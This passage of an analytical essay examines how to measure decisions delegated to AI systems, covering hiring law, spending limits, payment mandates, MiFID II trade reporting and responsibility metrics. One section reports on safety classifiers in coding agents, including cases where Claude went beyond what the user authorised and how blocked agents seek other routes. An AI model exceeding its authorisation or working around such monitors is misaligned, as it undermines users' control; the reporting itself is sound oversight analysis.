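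Some businesses asked California for something close to that. They proposed that a reviewer should need only the knowledge to analyse outputs "when appropriate", and shouldn't have to review each result. The California Privacy Protection Agency kept the requirement to review and analyse. This is the right choice for a delegated share, because the numerator counts individual decisions and a reviewer's general ability doesn't determine what happened in any one of them. Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output has the same merit.

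### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer receives 300 applications for a job. An AI system supplied by an outside company scores each one and recommends rejecting the 240 with the lowest scores. A recruiter, who can overrule the system, confirms 200 of those rejections, spending a few seconds on each. For the other 40, the recruiter reads the whole application, understands how the system produced the score, weighs the evidence and reaches the same conclusion, so all 240 applicants get the same rejection email.

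The table shows how each rule would most likely treat a single rejection, assuming the rule applies to both the employer and the applicant. "Delegated" means that the rejection, or the score it was based on, meets the rule's test for an automated or covered decision.

| Rule | Recruiter confirms in seconds | Recruiter examines the application and agrees |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Delegated, if low scores almost always lead to rejection | Possibly delegated, for the same reason |
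| UK, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | Delegated | Not delegated |
| California's rules | Delegated | Not delegated |
| Colorado, *Senate Bill 26-189* | Delegated | Presumed delegated under the October draft, unless the employer shows independent review |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Delegated | Depends on how much the score assisted the recruiter |

Most of the rules count the 200 hurried rejections as delegated, because the recruiter's click adds nothing. They differ on the 40 rejections that the recruiter reviewed carefully and agreed with. Under UK and Californian law, delegation depends on what the recruiter did, so the delegated share is 200 out of 240, or 83%. Under Colorado's draft presumption, the share starts at 100% and drops to 83% if the employer can document the 40 real reviews. Under the rule that counts only unapproved actions, it is zero.

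The answer under European law is the least certain. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a score passed from one company to another, and its argument about a gap in protection depended on there being three parties. If the employer had built the scoring system itself, it would have both the explanation and the duty to give it, so that argument would be much weaker. The answer would then depend on whether a decision given a few seconds of human attention is "solely" automated.

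Legal coverage also depends on facts unrelated to who decided. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's rules exempt businesses below certain thresholds, including annual revenue of roughly $28 million, while Colorado's law has no such exclusion. A recruiter at a small Californian firm could therefore approve every rejection without independent judgement, and the rules still would not cover the system. Even a large employer need not let applicants opt out if it uses the system solely to assess their ability to do the job and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Anyone computing a delegated share should therefore use the laws' tests of human involvement but not their exemptions.

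### Vagueness, cost and self-classification

Many firms regard these tests as unworkable. Businesses told the California Privacy Protection Agency that "human involvement" was too vague, that different firms would interpret "relevant" information differently, and that no reviewer could go through everything potentially relevant. The agency replied that the rule has to apply across many industries and situations, and that it clearly does not require a reviewer to analyse "all" information. This rules out the most extreme reading, but two honest auditors could still disagree about whether a recruiter who reads only the first page of every application meets the test.

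Workers' and privacy groups had the opposite worry, that employers would exploit the vagueness. In a comment published by EPIC, a US privacy group, a coalition warned that an employer could "self-certify" out of the rules by deciding that its system doesn't replace human decision-making. The employer wouldn't have to tell workers or the regulator that the system existed, so neither could challenge its assessment. Several commenters pointed to New York as proof that businesses behave this way.

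CDT cites a 2024 study of 391 employers in which researchers found few of the transparency notices that New York's Local Law 144 requires. An employer without a notice may be breaking the law, may not use an automated hiring system, or may have concluded that its system doesn't "substantially assist" anyone. The researchers couldn't tell these cases apart from outside, and CDT blames the law's wording for making compliance so hard to verify. The study therefore doesn't establish how many employers evaded the law, but it shows that a definition can be almost useless for measurement if firms apply it privately and publish nothing when they decide that it doesn't cover them.

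California's regulator rejects the comparison. It calls its definition a "performance-based standard", under which the reviewer's actual conduct determines whether a system is covered, whatever the business has written in its files. A business that wrongly classifies itself out of the rules is breaking the law, and the agency can act against it. This is a good answer to the claim that firms have a legal right to exempt themselves, but a weaker one to EPIC, because enforcement depends on someone discovering the misclassification, and a firm that considers its system exempt won't send the notices that would alert people to the system.

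Colorado's draft presumption deals with this problem by shifting the burden of proof. The employer would have to produce evidence that the recruiter reached an independent view, so the attorney general would not have to reconstruct what the recruiter was thinking. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption also covers a trained reviewer who agrees with an accurate system on independent grounds. The Chamber also argues that the presumption would weaken the incentive to conduct human review at all.

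The objection is correct about measurement. One would expect agreement both when a person rubber-stamps a machine's decisions and when the two competently judge the same facts, so a count based on agreement alone would overstate delegation, and by more as the system improved. But the draft allows rebuttal, which preserves some of the incentive. An employer can offer evidence if it keeps a short note of the recruiter's reasons for each of the 40 careful rejections, but not if it keeps only a record of 240 clicks.

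Those notes cost money, and spending a few minutes on each would be hard to justify for a $20 refund. They can also be faked, since a recruiter could have an AI system write the reasons. A firm can reduce the expense by examining and documenting only a random sample of approvals and estimating *q* from it. That is enough for a statistic, but not for an applicant who wants to know about a particular rejection. Without such a sample, an auditor can still report a range. The lower end counts only the actions that nobody approved, and the upper end also counts every approval that matched the system's proposal. For the shop after the manager's change of policy, with a clerk who never refuses anything, the range is 0% to 100%.

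## Actions taken within limits that humans set

A shop's manager allowed its AI agent to pay any refund under $50, and the agent paid 900 of them without asking anyone. Whether those refunds count as delegated decisions depends on how an auditor treats standing limits like this one.

On one view, the manager decided all 900. A tenant who sets up a standing order to pay $1,200 in rent every month makes one decision, and the bank's computers then make dozens of payments. Few people would say that the tenant had let the bank decide whether to pay the rent. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, point out that institutions already delegate authority by approving rules instead of each action, and argue that AI agents need the same arrangement. Companies that use agents often describe their role this way. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from a business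 research centre, describes how leaders at the telecoms company One NZ required that the company never get a price wrong for a customer. One NZ used this constraint to choose which customer interactions to automate, and its agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app. If setting the limits counts as making the decisions, none of those answers are delegated decisions as long as the agents stay within the limits.

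The opposing view is that whoever picks the particular action makes the decision. The $50 rule doesn't determine which customers get refunds, since one agent could refund everybody and another nobody while both obeyed it. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, writes that payment agents "can decide if, when, and how to transact" within predefined rules. On this view, all 900 refunds are delegated, as they are under the rule that counts unapproved actions.

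According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, an organisation ultimately sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them, but a system that proposes the options can still acquire real authority.

The standing order is a persuasive example because it fixes the payee, the amount and the date, so the bank has nothing left to choose. The $50 rule fixes much less. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how wide the limits are.

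### Choosing a range and choosing within it

Economists have studied this arrangement since Holmström's work in 1977. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes the classical model, in which a principal delegates a decision to an agent who is better informed but has somewhat different preferences. The principal chooses a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks the one he likes best. A larger set lets the agent use more of what he knows, but it also gives him more room to favour himself. Holmström proved that the best set in a simple version of the problem is an interval, meaning every value between two end points. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) showed that an interval is still best in a more general setting if the two parties' preferences are similar enough.

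To apply the simple version to refunds, suppose the right refund, *r*, is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The agent can work out *r* from the customer's message and photographs, but the manager can't see it. The agent is too generous and, without a cap, would always pay *r* + *b*. If the manager sets a cap *c*, the agent pays *r* + *b* or *c*, whichever is smaller.

Changing the cap makes a difference only when it binds, which happens when *r* is above *c* − *b*. The manager's best cap equals the average right refund in those cases, assuming that the cost of an error rises with its square:

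*c* = ((*c* − *b*) + 100) ÷ 2, which gives *c* = 100 − *b*

If the agent overpays by $10, the best cap is $90, and it binds only when the right refund is above $80. In the other 80% of cases, the agent pays what it would have paid without a cap. If the agent overpays by $30, the best cap is $70, and it binds in 60% of cases. If the agent overpays by $50, the best cap is $50 and always binds, so the agent pays $50 every time, which is what the manager would have chosen without any information.

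Although every refund complied with the manager's cap, the manager has therefore fixed the amount in 20%, 60% or 100% of cases, depending on the agent's bias. An auditor could look for the same pattern in real payments. If most are at the cap, the cap is probably setting the amount, and if they are spread out below it, the agent probably is.

The manager in this model knows how biased the agent is, but people who deploy AI agents often don't. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies the harder case, in which an AI system may be trying to help or to harm its user, and how to bound the damage by restricting the system's information and discretion. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that delegating every possible decision to an agent whose values differ from the principal's makes sense only if the two are almost perfectly aligned. Sensible principals will therefore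 nearly always impose some limit. If any limit at all made the human the decider, the delegated share would be close to zero almost everywhere, and readers would learn nothing from it.

The best set of permitted decisions can also exclude options in the middle of the range. Ball and Gao show that when the agent has to make an effort to learn the facts, the principal may do better to forbid the decision that an uninformed agent would favour. For example, a manager might ban half refunds because an agent that hadn't looked at the photographs would pay half. The distance between the lowest and highest permitted amounts is therefore only a rough guide to how much choice the agent has.

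### Delegation envelopes

Money is only one of the things that limits can cover. Armesto and Kolb define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that an agent may take on its own. An action must meet four conditions to be inside the envelope:

- It does what the person actually asked for.
- It relies on information that the organisation accepts, such as the current version of a policy.
- It uses a permitted method.
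- The organisation's rules give the agent the authority to do it.

One example is an agent that has to rebook an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It must use airline data less than 15 minutes old and follow the company's current travel policy. If the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare difference is at most $200, it can put a new fare on hold without asking anyone. It must ask a person about a visa problem or an international flight, and it must get approval before buying the ticket.

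The paper reports no experiments, and both authors are executives at a company that develops agent software. Its definition is still useful because it separates what an agent is allowed to do from who chose the specific action. An action inside the envelope is authorised, but several flights may meet all four conditions, and the agent picks one.

Armesto and Kolb propose measuring an envelope's size as a fraction of a declared "action space", the full set of actions under consideration. This fraction depends on what the auditor declares, which is a drawback when counting delegated decisions. A limit of $0 to $100 covers only 0.1% of the range from $0 to $100,000, but it doesn't restrict what an agent decides about a $40 kettle.

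How much a limit leaves an agent to decide depends on what is at stake in the particular case. Suppose an agent has to buy a named printer. If its limit is $95 to $100, its choice can change the bill by at most $5, and the person who set the limit can fairly claim to have decided what to spend. If the limit is $0 to $100,000, the agent decides almost everything about the cost, and the person has mostly just ruled out a disastrous overpayment.

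Even so, the size of a spending range can be a poor guide to how much an agent decides. An agent allowed to spend $95 to $100 on any birthday present has little say over the price but chooses the present. An agent allowed to pay a tax bill of up to $100,000 has no choice about the amount, because the tax office has already set it.

### Purchases under a payment mandate

Agent payment systems record some of these limits in a form an auditor could use. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of open rules for purchases by AI agents, and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two modes. In the "Human Present" mode, the user sees the final basket and approves both the purchase and the payment. In the "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves a set of constraints in advance, and the agent later assembles a purchase that meets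 them and approves it with its own cryptographic key.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives two examples of instructions that an agent carries out while the user is absent. One is to buy a particular pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The other is to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The shoe buyer has decided almost everything except the timing and the exact price, while the concertgoer has left the agent to judge what counts as close to the stage and whether better seats are worth another $300.

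AP2 calls the signed record of an authorisation a mandate. A mandate is "open" while it contains only constraints and "closed" once it refers to a specific purchase. A closed mandate records a human's approval if the user signed it but not if the agent did, although the specification uses the word "approves" for both. An auditor could tell from the mandates alone whether the user or the agent signed for each purchase, and how wide the limits were. In the sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the constraints allow one merchant and any amount from $0 to $200. The agent closes the mandate 13 seconds after its creation, at $199.

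The agent may also have a large part in setting the limits. Under AP2, the shopping agent works out what the user wants and drafts the mandate, which a screen that no language model controls then shows to the user for approval. The agent must repeat back what it expects to buy, and a merchant that is unsure it can meet the request can make the user return to confirm. These safeguards help, but a user can still approve a proposed limit of $200 as carelessly as the clerk approved the kettle refund. In that case, the claim that the user decided the purchase by setting its limits is weak.

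### Who decided on a trade

Securities regulators faced this problem before AI agents existed, because software was already choosing what to trade within limits set by people. The EU's main directive on securities markets, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm automatically determines details of an order with little or no human intervention. Those details can include whether to place the order, when, at what price or in what quantity. The definition excludes software that only routes orders to a trading venue.

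A regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017) requires investment firms to identify the person or algorithm responsible for each trade they report. Field 57 of the report identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, if the firm was trading for itself or had discretion over a client's money. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that determined how to execute the trade, for example by choosing the venue. Each algorithm needs its own designation, which the firm must use consistently. If a person and an algorithm both took part in the execution, the firm names whichever was "primarily responsible", using criteria it set beforehand.

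The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), a draft of the same rules, explains that regulators need these names because whoever makes an investment decision may be responsible for market abuse. That purpose favours the view that whoever picks the investment makes the decision. A client who lets a firm manage a portfolio at its discretion usually sets limits, such as a maximum proportion held in shares, but the report must still name the person or algorithm that picked the investment.

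Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 50,000 shares in a company and gives the order to software that splits it into small purchases over an afternoon. In the MiFID II transaction report, field 57 identifies the manager as responsible for the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the algorithm as responsible for execution. The algorithm's share of this trade is therefore 0% if measured by investment decision and 100% if measured by execution. MiFID II also classifies the trade as algorithmic.

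The same regulation gives some support to the view that an earlier choice can settle a later event. Firms don't have to report the expiry of a financial instrument on terms fixed in advance if the investor makes no investment decision then. Some trades under employee share plans are also exempt. The trading dates must be fixed and published, the investor must be unable to change the terms alone, and at least ten business days must pass between the investor's decision and the trade. The value can't exceed €1,000 for a one-off trade, or €500 a month for a series. In both cases, lawmakers accepted an earlier choice as sufficient only where it left the investor almost nothing to decide later, though they wrote the exemptions to determine what firms report, not to define who makes a decision.

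Regulators receive fields 57 and 59 with each report, but public totals for them are hard to find. FIX Trading Community, an industry group, notes that a separate "ALGO" flag is mandatory only for trades on a trading venue. It suggests a new flag for automated trades made elsewhere.

Estimates of high-frequency trading, a very fast form of algorithmic trading, can depend heavily on the definition. In 2014, before these reporting rules applied, ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, put it at 24% of the value traded when counting only firms flagged as high-frequency traders, and at 43% when using the lifetime of orders. The second figure was higher mainly because that method also picked up investment banks. By number of orders, the shares were 58% and 76%.

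### Approval by a classifier

Some coding agents now have a second AI system that checks their actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier acts as "a substitute for a human approver", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

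The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action, and errs towards blocking. The second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flags. Users can edit the classifier's instructions on which systems to trust, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow. The defaults include more than 20 rules for blocking, covering actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending private data outside.

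In Anthropic's tests, the complete system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's staff. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. That is about nine actions, too few to establish a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

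Cursor, a rival coding tool, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Most actions never reach the classifier, because existing permissions or an isolated environment already cover them. The 4% can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4%, because Anthropic's figure is the rate at which harmless actions are blocked by mistake.

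A block often doesn't bring in a human either. Both systems return the reason to the agent, which can look for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

An action counts as approved here only if a human consents to that particular action, so a classifier's permission is not approval. Suppose a coding agent takes 200 actions, 40 of which need a check. If a user approves each of those 40, 80% of the agent's actions are unapproved. If a classifier allows them instead, 100% are unapproved, although the agent has done the same work.

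The classifier has to do more interpretation than a bank's software does when it enforces a standing order, though someone who thinks that limit-setters decide could say that both merely enforce the user's wishes. The bank's software compares an amount and a date, whereas the classifier has to judge what the user meant by "clean up". Its answers may also be inconsistent on identical facts, in which case the limit hasn't settled whether the action is allowed. When testing Auto-review, Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that the classifier allowed six times out of ten and blocked the other four, and took these as a sign that the policy was underspecified.

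The classifier may still be a better safeguard than a tired human, since people accept most permission prompts anyway, though Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But even where the classifier is safer, the human still isn't the one deciding. An auditor should count these actions in a separate category, "allowed by a classifier", so that readers can include them in the delegated total or leave them out.

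### Totals, drift and defaults

The view that the people who set limits make the decisions is harder to defend when many actions add up. The manager who allowed refunds of up to $50 may have thought about a $50 loss, but the rule also lets the agent pay 10,000 such refunds in a month, at a cost of up to $500,000. An agent could also avoid the clerk by splitting a $500 refund into payments of less than $50. Armesto and Kolb show more generally that individually permitted steps can be forbidden in combination. For example, a company might let an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment.

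AP2 treats the size of each payment and the running total as separate constraints. A mandate that allows up to $200 a month for 12 months permits $2,400 in all, unless the user also sets a budget. Dakota, a payments company, warns in its documentation that if each payee has a separate budget, adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend without changing any amount the customer approved. Dakota therefore requires an overall limit before a customer can add a payee.

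Limits also change over time. MIT CISR's researchers report that marketing teams at One NZ review the audiences that AI selects before launching a campaign, but may give the AI more autonomy as they gain confidence in it. The teams are already developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. Someone may approve each increase in autonomy without ever considering how much has been delegated overall. A limit can even come to cover more decisions without anyone changing it. If the shop switches from furniture to kitchenware, a $50 rule that once covered a few small items will cover nearly everything.

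Many users probably don't know what their settings permit. Claude Code's auto mode works without the user writing any rules, and users have to run a command to see the defaults. Auto-review is now the default for new Cursor users. If nobody has changed the defaults, the person who set the limits works for the software company and knows nothing about the project. Users may also put little thought into the rules they write themselves. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had given blanket permission for whole classes of commands because it was convenient. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier.

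The view that the chooser decides has problems at the other extreme. Taken literally, it would count every automatic payment of a fixed rent as a delegated decision, because software triggered it. It would also credit a clerk who mechanically applies a precise refund policy, but not the manager who spent a week writing it. Simon's fireman, who uses the hose because an officer chose it, would count as having decided to use it. The view is plausible only if choosing requires at least two meaningfully different options.

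### A threshold for width

A defensible rule would be to credit the human with a decision only when the limits leave the AI system no choice that matters to the people affected. For money, an auditor could measure the spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest amounts the limits permit, divided by the highest. With a threshold of 10%, a decision within limits of $95 to $100 would be credited to the human because the spread is 5%, but one within limits of $0 to $100,000 would not, because the spread is 100%.

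The range of amounts an agent can spend doesn't fully show what has been delegated, because the agent may also choose the item, the recipient or the timing. Timing matters little for a pair of shoes but can determine whether a share purchase makes or loses money. The agent may also judge whether a condition holds. For example, a rule may require a full refund for anything that arrived broken. The amount is fixed, but an agent that judges from a photograph whether a kettle is broken decides whether the customer gets the refund.

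| Standing limits | What the agent can still choose | Who decided, at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1,200 in rent on the first of each month | Nothing | Human |
| Buy a named printer today from one shop for $95 to $100 | Up to $5 of the price | Human |
| Buy any birthday present for $95 to $100 | The present and the seller | Agent |
| Refund the receipt price if the courier recorded damage | Nothing | Human |
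| Refund the receipt price if the item looks broken | Whether to pay | Agent |
| Pay any refund under $50 | Whether to pay, and how much | Agent |

The limits should also include a ceiling on the total, and an identifiable person should have set or renewed them recently enough to know what they allow. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which is a good model for the second condition. Factory settings that a user has never read would fail that condition, so actions taken under them would count as delegated.

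The 10% threshold is a convention, and the right figure will vary. A supermarket that buys milk on a margin of 2% would find 10% far too loose, while a family booking a holiday might find it too strict. An auditor can handle this by publishing the share at two thresholds, such as 5% and 20%. If the two shares are close, the choice of threshold doesn't matter much.

In the shop, all 900 small refunds fail at either threshold, so the delegated share is 90% if the clerk's 100 approvals count as human decisions. For the 600 parcels that have a courier's damage report, the manager could replace the $50 rule with an instruction to refund the receipt price, and cap the month's total. The delegated share would then fall to 30%. Unlike the fall to zero when the clerk had to click through every refund, this one reflects a change in who decides the outcome, as long as the agent follows the courier's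 report rather than its own reading of the customer's photographs.

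## Measuring how far the AI shaped the outcome

Each definition so far assigns a decision entirely to a human or entirely to an AI system. An influence weight instead expresses the AI system's share of the decision as a number from 0 to 1. If an AI system has a weight of 0.6 in each of 50 hiring decisions, the employer has delegated the equivalent of 30 decisions.

The main argument for weights is that a system can settle most of a result before a human formally chooses it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an essay by a technology executive, points out that when a procurement director makes the final choice from an AI's list of suppliers, the system has already ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) traces the influence further back, to how a system defines what the decision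 is about, for example by treating need as a predicted cost or merit as a score.

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) describes this kind of influence in hiring, based on interviews with 22 US recruiters in late 2025. The recruiters generally believed they had the final say, but generative AI was helping to define job qualifications, write the rubrics for judging interviews and summarise what candidates said. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the recruiters had formal authority but may have had less real authority than they thought. How much less is unclear, because they described their work from memory and nobody observed whom they would have hired without AI.

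Yes-or-no rules also classify nearly identical cases differently, whereas a weight would barely change between them. With a 10% threshold for standing limits, a purchase counts as the human's decision if the limits are $91 to $100, but as the agent's if they are $89 to $100.

### A shortlist of ten

Suppose an AI system cuts 1,000 job applicants to a shortlist of ten, and a recruiter hires one of them. If an auditor counts applicants, the system decided 990 cases, because it rejected those people before the recruiter saw their names. It decided none if the auditor counts only the final choice of whom to hire.

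A measure based on information gives a figure in between. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so picking one of 1,000 equally likely applicants takes log₂(1,000) = 9.97 bits. The system cuts the field by a factor of 100, to ten applicants, which supplies log₂(100) = 6.64 bits, or about two-thirds of the total. The recruiter supplies the other third by choosing one of those ten.

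Assuming that all applicants have an equal chance greatly affects the result. Suppose the job requires a nursing licence and 900 of the 1,000 applicants don't have one. Any recruiter would have rejected them, so only 100 people had a chance, and choosing one of those takes 6.64 bits. The system supplies half of this by cutting the 100 to ten. Its share of the information falls from two-thirds to a half, though it still rejected 99% of the applicants.

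The order of the shortlist can matter too. If the recruiter hires the top-ranked person half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine, their choice supplies only about 2.6 bits. With 1,000 equally likely applicants, the system's share then rises to 74%.

None of these figures measures how well the system chose. A program that picked ten applicants at random would supply the same 6.64 bits as one that assessed every application carefully.

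### The responsibility quantification model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, extend the information approach to any process that a human and an automated system share. They want to measure causal responsibility, which is how much the human actually contributes to the outcome, whatever duties the human formally has. Their formula is

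Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the action finally taken, *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the pieces of information the system gathered, *Y*ₐ is its analysis, and *Y*ₛ is the action it selected. *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty about a result, measured in bits. It equals the sum, over all possible results, of each result's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. The vertical bar means "given".

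The formula therefore gives the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything the system did. Douer and Meyer credit all of this remainder to the human. A value of 1 means the system's work reveals nothing about the action, and 0 means it reveals the action completely. Subtracting the value from 1 gives a natural influence weight for the AI system.

If the system only makes a recommendation, *Y*, and the human chooses the action, *X*, the formula reduces to *H*(*X* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*). Suppose an AI system recommends yes and no equally often, and the human departs from it 10% of the time in both directions. The human also says yes half the time, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains given the recommendation is

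*H*(*X* | *Y*) = −0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

The human's responsibility is therefore 0.47, although the human overrode only 10% of the recommendations.

The figure is so high because entropy depends on how predictable the human's choices are. Someone who knew all the recommendations and the one-in-ten override rate still couldn't tell which recommendations the human would override. Each acceptance is expected and carries only 0.15 bits, while each override is surprising and carries 3.32 bits. Overrides therefore make up a tenth of the cases but account for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty.

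| Override rate, same in both directions | Human's responsibility | AI system's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

A person who always does the opposite of what the system recommends is as predictable as one who always follows it, which explains the odd-looking result in the last row.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets and involves a human before or during an attack. They assume the human makes the best possible use of the system. If the system is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human's responsibility falls below 20%. This needn't reflect carelessness, since it is sensible to rely more on a system that is more accurate.

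In the model, the human's responsibility is also the same whether they must authorise each attack or can only abort it, because the same information passes between human and machine. The rule that counts unapproved actions would treat these two arrangements as opposites. But the model does not account for time, and a person with three seconds to abort an attack may have much less control than someone whose consent the weapon must wait for.

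The model also describes real behaviour fairly well. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the responsibility calculated from participants' behaviour and with their own ratings of their contribution. The main exception was that people who were bad at the task relied too little on systems that were much better than they were.

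The most serious objection to the measure is that it counts random human error as responsibility. Suppose one clerk rejects 10% of an agent's proposals after finding mistakes in them, and another never reads the proposals but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. If the errors fall equally in both directions, both clerks score 0.47. The wrong button did change what happened to the customer, so Douer and Meyer could reply that they measure causes. But this makes the score a poor guide to human judgement, since a shop could lower its delegated share by employing clerks who make more random errors.

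The full formula can also understate a clerk's responsibility. If a clerk overrides the agent on every refund above $400, and the agent's data include the amount, an observer could predict each override from those data. The formula would then put the clerk's responsibility at zero, even though the clerk's rule changed the outcome.

Whoever defines the measure chooses which party gets credit for unexplained variation. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) makes the opposite choice for text. It divides the information that the output shares with the human's input by the total information in the output, so whatever the input doesn't explain counts as the machine's contribution.

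### What the human would have chosen alone

A counterfactual measure counts how often the outcome differs from what the human would have chosen without the AI system. The system gets no credit when a competent person independently reaches the same conclusion or when the human ignores its recommendation.

Each case happens only once, so a judge who has seen a recommendation can't reliably say what they would have decided without it. Comparing cases with and without a recommendation is misleading if people consult the system mainly on hard cases. Researchers therefore withhold the recommendation at random, so that the two groups of cases are alike on average. When the recommendation is withheld, the system still records what it would have recommended.

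*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release each arrested person without a deposit or require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scored the risk that the person would miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation. According to a 2024 version of the paper, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases when the judge could see it, and in 69.9% of the 943 cases when it was hidden.

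The judge disagreed with the tool in 30.1% of cases where the recommendation was hidden and 24.5% of cases where it was shown. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. If showing it never led the judge away from the tool's answer, it changed about 6% of decisions. If it sometimes did, the true figure is higher, but it can't exceed 54.6%, the sum of the two disagreement rates. The trial can't narrow this range without an assumption about how the judge reacted.

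The same counts show that Douer and Meyer's measure can overstate a tool's influence. In the visible cases, their formula gives the judge a responsibility of 0.83 and the tool a weight of 0.17. In the hidden cases, the tool still gets a weight of 0.09, although the judge never saw its recommendation. About half of the tool's apparent influence in the visible cases is therefore agreement that would have occurred anyway.

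Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

AI advice had much more influence in a hiring experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people complete a total of 1,526 scenarios, choosing three of five candidates to interview in each. People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice, but when the advice favoured one racial group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time.

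The researchers had matched the main candidates' qualifications, which left participants with little reason to resist the AI's advice. As Surati and colleagues note, the participants also weren't human resources professionals. The AI's influence may be weaker when an experienced recruiter compares candidates who clearly differ. Still, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without final human review. If recruiters behaved like the participants, a count of rejections made without human approval would miss most of the AI's influence.

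### Influence that agreement rates miss

A system can also change decisions without making people agree with it more often. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with child protection workers in a Colorado county. Teams of about five decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of households, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children, and workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

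Access to the score didn't change the overall rate of investigations or make workers noticeably more likely to investigate children with high scores. An auditor who measured influence by the link between scores and decisions would put the tool's influence near zero.

Yet the tool appears to have changed which children the workers investigated. They investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health, and hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. That fall was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068), but the result for a combined index of harm was significant (p = 0.046). Notes from the meetings suggest that a summary of the family's history helped workers focus on what was new in the latest report. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the tool influenced decisions, though it can't identify which ones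 changed.

Hiding a recommendation also leaves the AI's earlier influences in place. If AI wrote the job criteria and the interview rubric, hiding its final ranking from half the recruiters wouldn't show what they would have done alone. The shortlist's effect is hard to test too, since few employers would pay a recruiter to read all 1,000 applications. A cheaper test would be to add ten randomly chosen rejected applicants to some shortlists, without labelling them, and see how often recruiters hire one. That would show whether the shortlisting removes people recruiters would have wanted, but not whom they would have hired from the full pool.

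Deciding "alone" can mean two things, because a doctor who has never used a diagnostic tool may decide differently from one who has used it for a year and loses access today. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the effect of first seeing a tool from the effects of getting used to it and of losing it. They show that randomising case by case gives biased results if people come to trust the tool too much, tire of its alerts or gradually learn when to rely on it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure.

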